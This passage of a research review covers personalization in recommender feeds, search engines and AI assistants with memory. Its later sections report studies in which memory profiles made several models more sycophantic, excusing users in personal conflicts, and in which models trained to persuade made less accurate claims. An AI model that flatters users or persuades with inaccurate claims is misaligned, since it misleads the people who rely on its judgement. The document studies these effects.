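People also act for the benefit of strangers. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 57 of 100 people thought that their interactions affected what others saw, and 32 had deliberately interacted or avoided interacting for that reason. Most who boosted something wanted to help creators or causes they supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money, so that more people would see it. Some of those who avoided interacting were trying to stop misinformation or other harmful posts from spreading.

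Similar concerns can determine which tactic a person uses on their own feed. One participant in Li and colleagues' study swiped past unwanted posts instead of marking them "Not interested", because she thought too many marks might keep a post from people who needed it.

Groups of users have organized around the belief that platforms suppress certain creators. On TikTok, readers have encouraged one another to interact with books by marginalized authors. Fedorova and colleagues ask when such a campaign could work on a service that uses collaborative filtering. In their model, the service's data is a table of users and items. The software summarizes this table using a few strong patterns and discards the weak ones, including the tastes of small groups.

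For example, suppose 100 readers score a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while four readers do the reverse. The table of scores contains two patterns, with strengths (singular values) of 10 and 2, the square roots of 100 and 4. If the service discards every pattern weaker than 3, it has no estimate of what the four readers like and recommends the popular book to them too.

Now suppose 50 of the majority score the niche book 0.8. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to 4.1, so the service keeps it and recommends the niche book to the four readers who want it. The 50 helpers still get the popular book, because its score of 1 is higher than 0.8. If they had exaggerated further, the service might have started recommending the niche book to them too.

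Fedorova and colleagues also tried this on data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend books, then altered the records so that 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers appeared to have read certain niche books. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the researchers edited records rather than running a real campaign, and few campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers. People who use bots or coordinated reviews to push a product could also use this technique.

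### When strategization helps the service

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show that steering can benefit both the user and the service, even though it can look like sabotage to the service. In their model, the service first commits to a method for turning behaviour into recommendations. The user knows the method and behaves in whatever way will get the best results in the long run. Because the user doesn't mind how soon those results come, the service can't remove the incentive to steer by waiting before it uses new data.

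The main example is a film service that can describe a user in only three ways, as liking horror, liking comedy, or liking both equally. Suppose a viewer enjoys the 80 percent of horror films that are violent and the 40 percent of comedies that are gentle. (These percentages are invented.) A naive viewer clicks on every film they enjoy. The service therefore classifies them as liking both equally and shows them half horror and half comedy, and they click on 60 of every 100 films.

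A strategic viewer ignores all the comedies, even those they would enjoy. The service classes them as a horror fan and shows them almost nothing but horror, so they click on about 80 of every 100 films it shows. The pretence makes up for the service's crude user model, so the viewer sees more films they enjoy and the service gets more clicks.

The gain depends on the user and the service having roughly the same interests. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that if their interests coincide exactly, a strategic user never leaves the service worse off than a naive one under the same algorithm. The gain also depends on the user understanding the algorithm. The model assumes this, but research on folk theories gives reason to doubt it. For example, a viewer who hides a love of comedy from a service that would not have recommended too much of it misses out on comedies without gaining anything.

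### Why the data mislead

When viewers choose their clicks to steer recommendations, a service can mispredict how they will respond to a change. Suppose it considers a filter that removes violent films and crude comedies. One viewer's records show clicks only on violent horror, so the service predicts that their clicks will fall sharply. In fact, the viewer would start clicking on comedies and ignoring horror. The service would then reclassify them as a comedy fan and show them the remaining comedies, which are all gentle. Their clicks would rise from about 80 per 100 to nearly 100.

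Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that a service can predict its results correctly under its current algorithm and still expect a filter on toxic content to reduce clicks when the filter would increase them. They also prove more generally that even if a service can describe behaviour almost perfectly and changes its algorithm only slightly, its forecast for a strategic user can be about as wrong as possible. For a naive user, the error shrinks towards zero as the service's descriptions become more detailed.

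The theorem establishes that some user and some small change would produce such an error, not that most would. A typical forecast might be only slightly off. To know how large the errors usually are, a company would have to compare its forecasts with what happened after it changed its algorithm, and check whether the largest errors came from users who strategize.

More detailed descriptions don't always help either. If the service added a fourth type of user, the viewer might no longer pass for an ordinary horror fan. They would then have to distort their behaviour even more to get a tolerable feed, and the service could get fewer clicks.

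Testing a new algorithm on live users doesn't require forecasting from old records, but the results can still be hard to interpret. Cen and colleagues describe a test in which a new algorithm gets more likes. Users may be pressing "like" more often because they find the new suggestions worse and want to push the algorithm towards better ones, though the company would normally take the extra likes as approval.

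Switching to a less obvious signal may help a platform only briefly. If Facebook noticed that people were using likes selectively, it could instead track how long they paused on each post. Once users found out, they could change how they scroll. Researchers have documented this among TikTok users who learned that TikTok tracks scrolling.

There is little evidence from live platforms. No field experiment seems to have isolated deliberate steering yet, as the music-player study tried to do. But *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a related problem. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good, which backfired by making the platform more engaging, and the change persisted after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommendation algorithm, which learned from the behaviour the campaign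 prompted and changed people's feeds.

Those users were responding to a campaign, not trying to train the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't measure strategization. It does show, on a real platform, that software can treat behaviour prompted by a campaign as ordinary evidence of taste, and that the effects can last after the campaign ends. The researchers add that a platform could exploit this by using well-designed campaigns to discover interests missing from its user models.

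### What a trustworthy algorithm requires

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry argue that a service should remove people's reasons to strategize instead of trying to outwit them. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy (κ is the Greek letter kappa) if it meets two conditions:

1. A user can't do better in the long run by strategizing than by behaving naively.
2. A naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ.

The film service fails the first condition because pretending to dislike comedy raises the viewer's score from 60 to 80. If the service learned to distinguish violent horror from tame horror and gentle comedies from crude ones, it could show this viewer only films they enjoy. The viewer would then score 100 by behaving honestly. Pretending could not raise that score, so the service would be trustworthy for this viewer for any κ up to 100.

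The second condition excludes services that discourage strategizing by being useless. If a video site showed only videos that everyone hates, users would have no reason to strategize, because nothing they did would improve their recommendations, but they would also have no reason to stay on the site.

A service can fail the first condition because its user model has no description that fits the person, as with the film viewer. It can also miss preferences that change from day to day. Someone who wants serious videos on some evenings and junk on others may open two YouTube accounts, because a single account would mix the two kinds of recommendations. Or the algorithm may respond too strongly to one action, as when one click on a cat video brings ten more. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest letting people choose between several algorithms and making it easy to give feedback, so that saying what they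 want takes less effort than pretending.

Unreliable data and departing users both harm a platform, but Cen, Ilyas and Mądry accept that some platforms may gain enough from users' strategic behaviour to tolerate these harms. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, a platform that aims to maximise interactions benefits even from a protest campaign, because the protesters click more than they otherwise would.

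A company that did build such an algorithm might still receive strategic data for some time. The definition concerns what the algorithm does, but people act on what they believe it does, and they may carry those beliefs over from other services. If Cen and colleagues are right about habit, some of their listeners were still following rules they had learned on Spotify, even though the player in the study chose every song at random.

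## How search ranking shapes what people ask, read and publish

People tell a search engine what they want by typing a query, which is a clearer signal than the clicks a feed uses to infer their interests. But the wording of the query also affects the results. Two people can get different results because the engine has different information about them or because they typed different words. Only the first is personalization, and much of the evidence about search concerns effects that would occur even if everyone who typed the same words got the same results.

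### How a search engine tailors its results

A search engine can tailor a results page in two main ways. Query rewriting changes or adds to the user's words before the search, such as by treating "pizza" as "pizza in Boston" for somebody in Boston. Re-ranking changes the order of the pages found. Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two caused a difference in results.

In its help pages, Google distinguishes personalization from what it calls context. Context includes the searcher's location, language, device and recent searches. Personalization uses information from the person's account, such as their search history, and may move a result up the page or put a block of videos above the web links. Google says it personalizes only some results and the effect is sometimes too small to see. Signed-in users can check the effect on a query with a "Try without" link at the bottom of the page.

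Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists the account information that Google can use for personalization, which covers age, gender, home and work addresses, saved places, activity on other Google services and data from linked outside services. Turning the setting off stops this use of the account, but Google still considers context. Autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a query as the user types, can still offer the user's own past searches.

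### An early measurement

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) was one of the first careful attempts to measure how much Google personalized its results. This is difficult because two identical searches can produce different results even without personalization, since Google constantly updates its index, its data centres aren't perfectly synchronized, and it runs experiments on its users.

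The researchers paid 200 Americans with Google accounts to run 80 searches each through a computer that the researchers controlled. Whenever a participant's search went through, two newly created accounts ran the same search at the same moment. Any difference between the two new accounts had to be noise, so the researchers estimated personalization as

P(participant's result differs from a new account's) − P(the new accounts' results differ from each other).

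The measured effect of personalization on Google averaged 11.7 percentage points across the ten positions on the page. This is a lower bound, because the set-up required an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some kinds of personalization. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of the study, reported 15.8 percent for Bing.

To find out what changes search results, Hannak and colleagues created accounts that differed in only one respect and used them to run 120 queries a day for a week. Location changed both the results and their order, while being logged in changed only the order. The browser, the operating system, and the age and gender on the account made no measurable difference.

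Past behaviour also made little difference. Some accounts spent the week searching for, clicking on or visiting sites popular with a particular group, such as people earning over $150,000, and got about the same results as accounts with no history. The only effect was a short-lived "carry-over" from one search to the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" got results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. The carry-over was gone after ten minutes.

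The 11.7 percent figure is weak evidence for a filter bubble. Many of the differences were local, such as the addresses of different branches of a shop. The differences were also concentrated lower down the page. In the tests that varied login status or location, the top result changed only 5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the seventh. But a week of invented browsing is a poor substitute for years of real use, and Hannak and colleagues say they can't rule out kinds of personalization they didn't test.

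### From reordered links to personal answers

Google later told CNBC that it personalized very little beyond location and the immediate context of a previous search. According to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*, the company had found in tests that further personalization rarely improved the results.

A more recent audit, *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), casts some doubt on this. It used bots, some with cookies from earlier browsing, to search for terms related to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Browsing history made results more variable, even though the bots had no Google accounts. The difference was statistically significant only on Google, possibly because the bots' histories were short and crude. The audit shows that browsing history can affect results for some contentious queries, but not that it pushes people towards the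 side they already favour.

Since then, Google has begun to use far more personal information in its AI-written answers. In January 2026, Google announced in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* that paying subscribers in the United States could connect their Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, a version of Google Search that gives written answers to questions instead of a list of links. For a family planning a trip, AI Mode might read the hotel booking in their email and suggest an ice-cream parlour because their photos contain many ice-cream selfies.

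On November 23, 2026, Google began connecting Wallet to AI Mode, which lets AI Mode read information about a person's spending. Drive documents and chats in the Gemini app will follow within weeks. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reports that AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, will also give more weight to recent searches. An icon will soon show what context AI Mode used for a tailored answer, and users can correct that context by typing, for example, "I'm no longer a vegetarian."

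People have to opt in to connect these apps, but Google encourages them to with pop-ups that say "Supercharge Search", according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*. Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* that a change to Google's privacy policy also allows insights from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts to influence the ads in AI Mode.

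Google's January announcement includes an example that could easily become a self-reinforcing loop. Its author was looking for sneakers, and AI Mode suggested a new style from a brand the author had just bought. The author bought them "instantly" and presents this as a discovery, which it may have been. But if the receipt went to Gmail, AI Mode then had two purchases as evidence of a preference for that brand, even though its suggestion had partly led to the second.

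It is hard to say how much these connections change the answers, because most of the published evidence comes from Google's own descriptions. To test this with Hannak and colleagues' method, researchers would have to compare the products, claims or sources in the answers rather than the exact text, since an AI system may word its answer differently each time, even for two new accounts. They would also need accounts with realistic emails, photos and purchases, which are much harder to fake than a week of browsing.

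### The order of results and the words in the box

People click disproportionately on results near the top of the page, partly because the best results are usually there and partly because people rarely scroll far enough to see the rest. Suppose 60 of every 100 people look at the first result and 10 look at the seventh, and half of the people who look at each result click on it. The first gets 30 clicks and the seventh gets 5, although they are equally appealing. An engine that ranked results by clicks would keep the first result at the top. This is the loop from the two-genre example, and it can occur without a model of any individual user.

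Laboratory experiments suggest that search rankings can also shift people's political views when results favouring one candidate or side appear at the top. Researchers call this the search engine manipulation effect. Because the experimenters impose the slanted order themselves, these studies are evidence of what a biased ranking could do, but not of what personalized ranking does or how biased real rankings are.

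Autocomplete suggests queries before any results appear. A person who types "is coffee" and accepts the suggestion "is coffee bad for you" may see different results than their own question would have produced. Audits such as *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) examine suggestions for bias. To learn whether suggestions change what people ask, researchers would have to randomly assign users different suggestions and record their final queries.

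### Queries that reflect what people already believe

Even without suggestions, people's queries tend to lean towards what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six subjects, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a query to learn more about each. Depending on the subject, between 9 and 34 percent of the queries leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. The direction of the queries correlated weakly with people's existing beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24.

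The correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Most people apparently weren't trying to protect their opinions. Only 8 percent said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed, and the pattern remained when they were excluded.

Leung and Urminsky then assigned queries at random. People who searched Google for the benefits of caffeine afterwards rated its health effects at 5.06 on a seven-point scale, those who searched for its risks rated them at 3.51, and those who searched for both rated them at 4.43. The other five topics showed the same pattern to varying degrees. To check whether the wording of the query alone was responsible, they gave another group the different caffeine queries but showed everyone the same results. Beliefs in that group didn't differ measurably by query.

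Search results could affect behaviour too. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 percent of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 percent of those who searched for its risks.

These gaps overstate the everyday effect because they compare two opposite queries, and most people write neither. Another study, with 751 participants, came closer to ordinary use. Some participants used their own queries about caffeine, while the rest all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those given the same query, two people who started one point apart were still about 0.55 points apart after searching. Among those who used their own, the gap was about 0.14 points wider. Narrow queries therefore help to explain why beliefs persist after a search, but most of the difference between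 people remained even when they all used the same broad query.

This can happen without personalization, even if the engine gives everyone who types "caffeine health risks" the same page. It also happened with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, which moved people's beliefs toward the view the question implied, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. Personalization could strengthen the effect if an engine used someone's past one-sided queries to choose later results, but these studies didn't test that.

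Getting people to correct for their own queries had limited success. A second search didn't help, but asking people beforehand to consider how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points. Changing the results was more promising. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that mixed results for the person's own query with results for a broader one, and a chatbot that gave a range of perspectives. Both changed people's beliefs, and users rated the broader results and answers about as useful and relevant as the narrower ones.

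A change in belief isn't necessarily an improvement. Giving benefits and risks equal space is reasonable for caffeine, which has both, but on whether vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equal space would make the evidence seem far more evenly divided than it is. Somebody has to decide what counts as a broad answer, and that decision would affect everyone who asks.

The effect of searching also depends on the available results. In the first study in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched online to check a news story were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true, and 7.2 points more likely to rate a true one as true. By contrast, *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching reduced belief in misinformation about Korean residents of Japan. The reduction was largest among people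 who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for confirmation. Good results can therefore outweigh the narrow search effect.

### What Google showed and what people chose

To separate the engine's influence from the user's, researchers need to record both the results people saw and the ones they chose. Robertson, Green and colleagues did this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; published in *Nature* in 2023). Around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results each of them saw. The researchers also collected the results people followed and all the sites they visited, whether or not they came from Google.

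Each news site's score ranges from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results people saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they followed from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News they visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

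In 2020, the partisan gap in the results Google showed people was about as large as the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Differences in people's queries and demographics largely explained it. People's choices from the results were more partisan than the results themselves, and their overall browsing was more partisan still.

In 2020, 0.72 percent of the Google result pages that an average participant saw contained at least one unreliable news site, and such sites made up 2.03 percent of the news results they followed. Strong Republicans generally visited more unreliable news sites than strong Democrats did, though Google didn't show them more of these sites.

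This is good evidence against a strong partisan filter bubble in Google's results at the time. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices were the main cause of partisan and unreliable news consumption. But those choices also affected the results people saw, since they wrote the queries. The study compared groups of people and didn't switch personalization off, so it can't show exactly how much personalization contributed.

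The findings don't necessarily conflict with Leung and Urminsky's, because the two studies measured different things. Robertson and colleagues gave each site a single score, so if one person searched for "nuclear energy is good" and another for "nuclear energy is bad", they could get opposite articles from the same newspapers and the partisan gap would still be zero. Most everyday queries also have nothing to do with politics.

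### What publishers gain by adapting

People who publish, sell or offer services also respond to rankings. A video maker might post in the evening because they think early views help, or a shop might cut a price to climb a marketplace's list. A freelancer might turn down difficult clients to protect the rating that a hiring site uses to rank them. In these hypothetical cases, people strategize as listeners and viewers do, but their aim is to be seen rather than to improve what they are shown. The feedback can also be faster, since a seller can change a price and check the new position the same day.

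When many freelancers adapt to a ranking by turning down difficult clients, the ranking can become less informative, because a high rating then partly reflects whom they chose to work for. Clients with hard projects may struggle to find anyone, even as ratings on the site rise. This could happen even if every client sees the same ranking.

Qin and colleagues incorrectly report that a 2013 paper by Hannak and colleagues found users adjusting their behaviour, for instance by timing their posts, to become more visible in search rankings. In that study, participants and automated accounts ran searches that the researchers had chosen, and the study didn't examine posting. Some TikTok users believe that posting time matters, but that belief doesn't show how they act.

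Adapting websites to search rankings is an established trade called search engine optimization (SEO). A site owner might put the words that people search for in a headline, or write a page for each common question. AI answers change what this work can achieve, because a page can now supply part of an answer without anyone visiting it.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1 percent of visits. They also clicked less overall on these pages and more often ended their browsing session there. These associations remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and for features of a query that make an Overview more likely. They may still partly reflect the kinds of question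 that get an Overview, such as requests for a quick fact.

At that rate, an Overview that appears 100,000 times would lead to a click about 1,000 times, with those clicks divided among all the sources it cites. A newspaper funded by advertising or subscriptions gains little from being quoted, while a hotel can gain a booking just by being named. Businesses like hotels therefore have more reason than newspapers to write pages for AI systems to quote, perhaps with short, self-contained claims that are easy to reuse. If they do, and newspapers cut back, AI answers will have more promotional material and less reporting to draw on.

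Personalized answers make it harder for a shop to know where it ranks. When most people see a similar ranking, a shop can search for "winter coat" and see roughly where it appears to customers. If AI Mode also considers each shopper's past purchases and travel plans, there is no single position to check. Montti (2026), in *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO*, predicts that this could fundamentally change search engine optimization. Shops might put less effort into their pages and more into winning a first purchase, because a receipt in a customer's inbox could influence later recommendations in a way that a competitor's website can't.

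When publishers change what they write, the change also affects people who have turned personalization off, because they search the same web. As with social media feeds, an experiment that switched personalization off for only some users would miss this effect.

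## How AI assistants that remember users affect them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot can draw on what a person has told them over months of conversation, which may include details about their health, marriage and worries about work. A search engine with access to a person's receipts has much less to draw on. An assistant also writes its own answers, so this information can affect every sentence.

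### How an assistant is personalized

The language model behind an assistant is usually the same for everyone. Personalization mostly works by adding text about the user to the model's input, which doesn't change the numbers the model learned in training. For example, when a user mentions a gluten allergy, the software may save a short note. When the same user asks for a recipe a month later, the software looks for relevant notes and old chats and puts them in the input along with the question.

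Users can write part of m themselves. Custom instructions are standing directions, such as "I'm a nurse, so skip the basics". A persona is a role for the model to play, such as a strict tutor.

Training on feedback changes the model's parameters, θ. If a company trains a model to give the kinds of answers that most users rate highly, the change affects everyone who uses it, including people who have turned memory off. Developers can also train a model on one person's data. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jones and colleagues did this with people's social media posts, and that many participants called the resulting models creepy, invasive or uncanny.

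### What the main assistants remember

In late 2026, memory is generally on unless the user turns it off. Anthropic turns it on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, according to its announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Microsoft does the same for Copilot, except in Brazil, South Korea and several other countries where personalization is unavailable. Popular Science reports that ChatGPT's memory is on by default, and PPC Land reports that Gemini's was too when Google launched it in the UK in April 2026. Users must opt in separately to connect Gmail or Google Photos to Gemini.

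| Assistant | Memory on personal accounts | Health and other sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | May enter memory if the user mentions them |
| Claude | On by default | Stored only if the user allows it |
| Copilot | On by default where available | Excluded by design, except in the optional Copilot Health |
| Gemini | On by default at the UK launch | May influence answers if the user mentions them |

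The companies also differ on advertising. Microsoft uses adults' Copilot conversations to tailor ads if their settings allow both personalization and personalized ads. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT saved 96 percent of these memories without an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory". About half of the memories contained psychological information such as goals, beliefs or emotions. One recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

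ChatGPT had saved health information about 35 percent of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74 percent of the time. They also come from an older version of the memory system, which kept a list of separate facts. In *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes a newer version that continually updates a broader summary.

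Dash and colleagues found that 84 percent of the memories were based directly on what users had said. The others matter because a wrong note can reinforce itself. If an assistant wrongly records that someone is a beginner at programming, it may offer only simple code. The person's next questions will then be about simple code, which seems to confirm the note. Even an accurate note can go out of date as the person learns.

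### What users gain

The most obvious benefit of memory is that people don't have to repeat themselves. Someone who has explained their job can later ask for help with a report without explaining the job again. A person who uses a screen reader can ask once for answers without tables. An assistant can also use remembered details to skip the definition of blood pressure for a nurse, or to explain what a standard deviation is to someone who has never studied statistics.

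Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's measurements of how ChatGPT's memory changed between 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent. The memory improved, but these figures don't measure how much time it saves or whether people learn more. Researchers could measure that by giving people the same tasks with memory on and off, then comparing how long they take and how well they do.

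### Why an assistant isn't like a feed

A feed selects from things other people have made, while an assistant produces the content and can change its tone, examples and argument to suit the user. Two people who ask an assistant whether to leave their jobs may therefore get opposite advice.

The exogeneity assumption is even harder to apply to assistants that remember users. A film service can compare how thousands of people react to the same film, but an assistant's answer may have only one reader. The answer's content also already depends on the assistant's model of the user, so the reaction can't be attributed to a fixed item. And because the user normally sees one answer instead of ten options, there is no record of what they passed over.

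An assistant can learn more about a user from conversation than from clicks. Saying "That's too technical" makes the problem much clearer than skipping a video does. But people describe events from their own point of view, and an assistant advising someone about a quarrel with a flatmate can't ask the flatmate for their side.

Memory can also affect what an assistant looks up. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to improve a web search, for example by adding a person's diet to a search for restaurants. If it also knew the person's beliefs, it could slant its queries toward them, as Leung and Urminsky found people do in their own searches.

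### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them more than it should. Jain and colleagues tested whether giving a model more information about a user makes it more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the accounts from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

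Each model answered with no context, with a student's past chats in its input, and with a short memory profile that a model wrote from those chats. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time. The table shows each model's sycophancy rate without context and the estimated change in percentage points.

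| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

By these estimates, adding a memory profile would raise the share of cases in which Gemini excuses the user from about three in ten to more than seven in ten. Surprisingly, a short profile had a larger effect than the full chats it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have led the model to be supportive. The experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from that of the facts in the profile.

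Other results suggest that the facts weren't the main cause. A model's accuracy in describing a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it agreed with them. Some models became more sycophantic even when the researchers filled the input with machine-written conversations unrelated to the student. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model responded to many of the long inputs with gibberish, which the researchers had to exclude.

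The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that memory doesn't inevitably make a model more agreeable. All five models date from 2025, and the researchers built their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the companies' memory features directly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that memory can make a model much more agreeable, but it doesn't show how agreeable any particular assistant is now.

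Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adopt a user's political point of view. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. Students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the answers matched their views. Giving the models a student's chats made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could infer the student's politics. When the student rated the model's description of their politics "very accurate", the answers scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT than when the model made no guess.

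Students gave different ratings to answers written with and without their chats as context 48 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that context often changes the substance of an answer. But the models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and the prompt let the models choose any policy. The researchers could have measured how much of the difference came from that variation by having students rate two answers that were both written without context.

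### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares people who got sycophantic AI answers about a conflict with people who got less sycophantic ones. The effects below are in points on the rating scales, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy | 95% interval |
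|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 | 0.84 to 1.32 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.53 | −0.79 to −0.27 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.38 | 0.19 to 0.56 |

People with a more favourable attitude to AI became even more convinced that they were right. Sycophancy also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and morals.

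These are stated intentions, and someone who says they won't apologize may still do so the next morning. The sycophantic answers may also have been right in some cases, since people sometimes blame themselves too much. But it is worrying that people gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to make up with the other person. If a company trains its model on those ratings, or keeps whichever version brings more people back, it will tend to make the model more sycophantic without intending to.

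No experiment here tests the whole path from memory to agreement to a person's judgement, but a rough calculation can combine results from two papers. If a memory profile makes an agreeable answer 45 percentage points more likely, as it did for Gemini, and such an answer raises a person's belief that they were right by 1.08 points, then the profile would raise that belief by about 0.49 points on average. For GPT 5.1, the effect would be close to zero. The calculation assumes that the sycophantic answers in both papers were equally one-sided, which may not be true. Jain and colleagues counted any answer that didn't suggest fault as sycophantic, and some of those may have been quite mild.

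Using an assistant over a long period may affect people differently from getting one-off advice. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who, over 300 hours of conversation, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. The case shows that a user can form such beliefs during long exchanges, but not whether the accumulated context caused them. Testing this would require an experiment in which people use an assistant with or without memory for months, and researchers ask both them and their friends how they have behaved.

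### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

An assistant could also use the information it has about people to change their minds. The results of experiments on this seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an experiment, probably the one by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which a personalized version of GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans on a wide range of political topics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The paper concludes that both are likely to matter more than personalization.

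Both findings can be true. In an invented example, a human shifts people's opinions by 5 points on a 100-point scale, an AI without personal data by 8, and the same AI with personal data by 8.5. The personalized AI beats the human by 3.5 points, but the data account for only 0.5 of them. A 51 percent gain from training, by contrast, would raise the AI's effect from 8 points to about 12. To find out what personal data add, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without the data, rather than compare a personalized AI with a human.

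*Personalized to Persuade* describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues that have a similar problem. Participants talked to a chatbot that tailored its answers to their political preferences, and a later analysis found that personalization was the most persuasive strategy. But none of the experiments had a group that got untailored answers. A chatbot may personalize more when a conversation is already going well, which would make the strategy look more effective than it is.

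The kind of data could matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to someone's age or opinions shouldn't help unless those matter to them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest another reason for tailoring's small effect. The most effective methods worked by getting models to supply more information, and an argument full of facts may persuade a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old about equally. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that these methods made the models less accurate.

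This is strong evidence that personalization isn't the main source of an AI's power to persuade people about politics. It is weaker evidence about an assistant with months of chats that show whom a person trusts and what they fear, especially on personal decisions such as whether to take a job or buy a car. People may have less fixed opinions about these decisions, and the assistant may have much more relevant information.

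### Managing what an assistant knows

People can also be strategic about what they let an assistant remember. Someone might not tell an assistant about a divorce so that it doesn't come up when they ask for holiday ideas. They might also edit its memory, or use a chat that it won't remember. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a page where Gemini users can see and correct what it has remembered about their work, relationships and interests, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*. Claude has a similar list of topics, and incognito chats that don't add to its memory.

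Little evidence shows how often people deliberately steer an assistant's memory or hide things from it. Of the 80 ChatGPT users that Dash and colleagues studied, 25 had explicitly asked for a change to its memory. That shows some deliberate steering, but most of the requests could have been for convenience. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants could delete any exchange they didn't want to share, and only six did, removing 14 questions in all. They were hiding these from researchers rather than from an assistant's memory, and participants may have asked their more private questions elsewhere.

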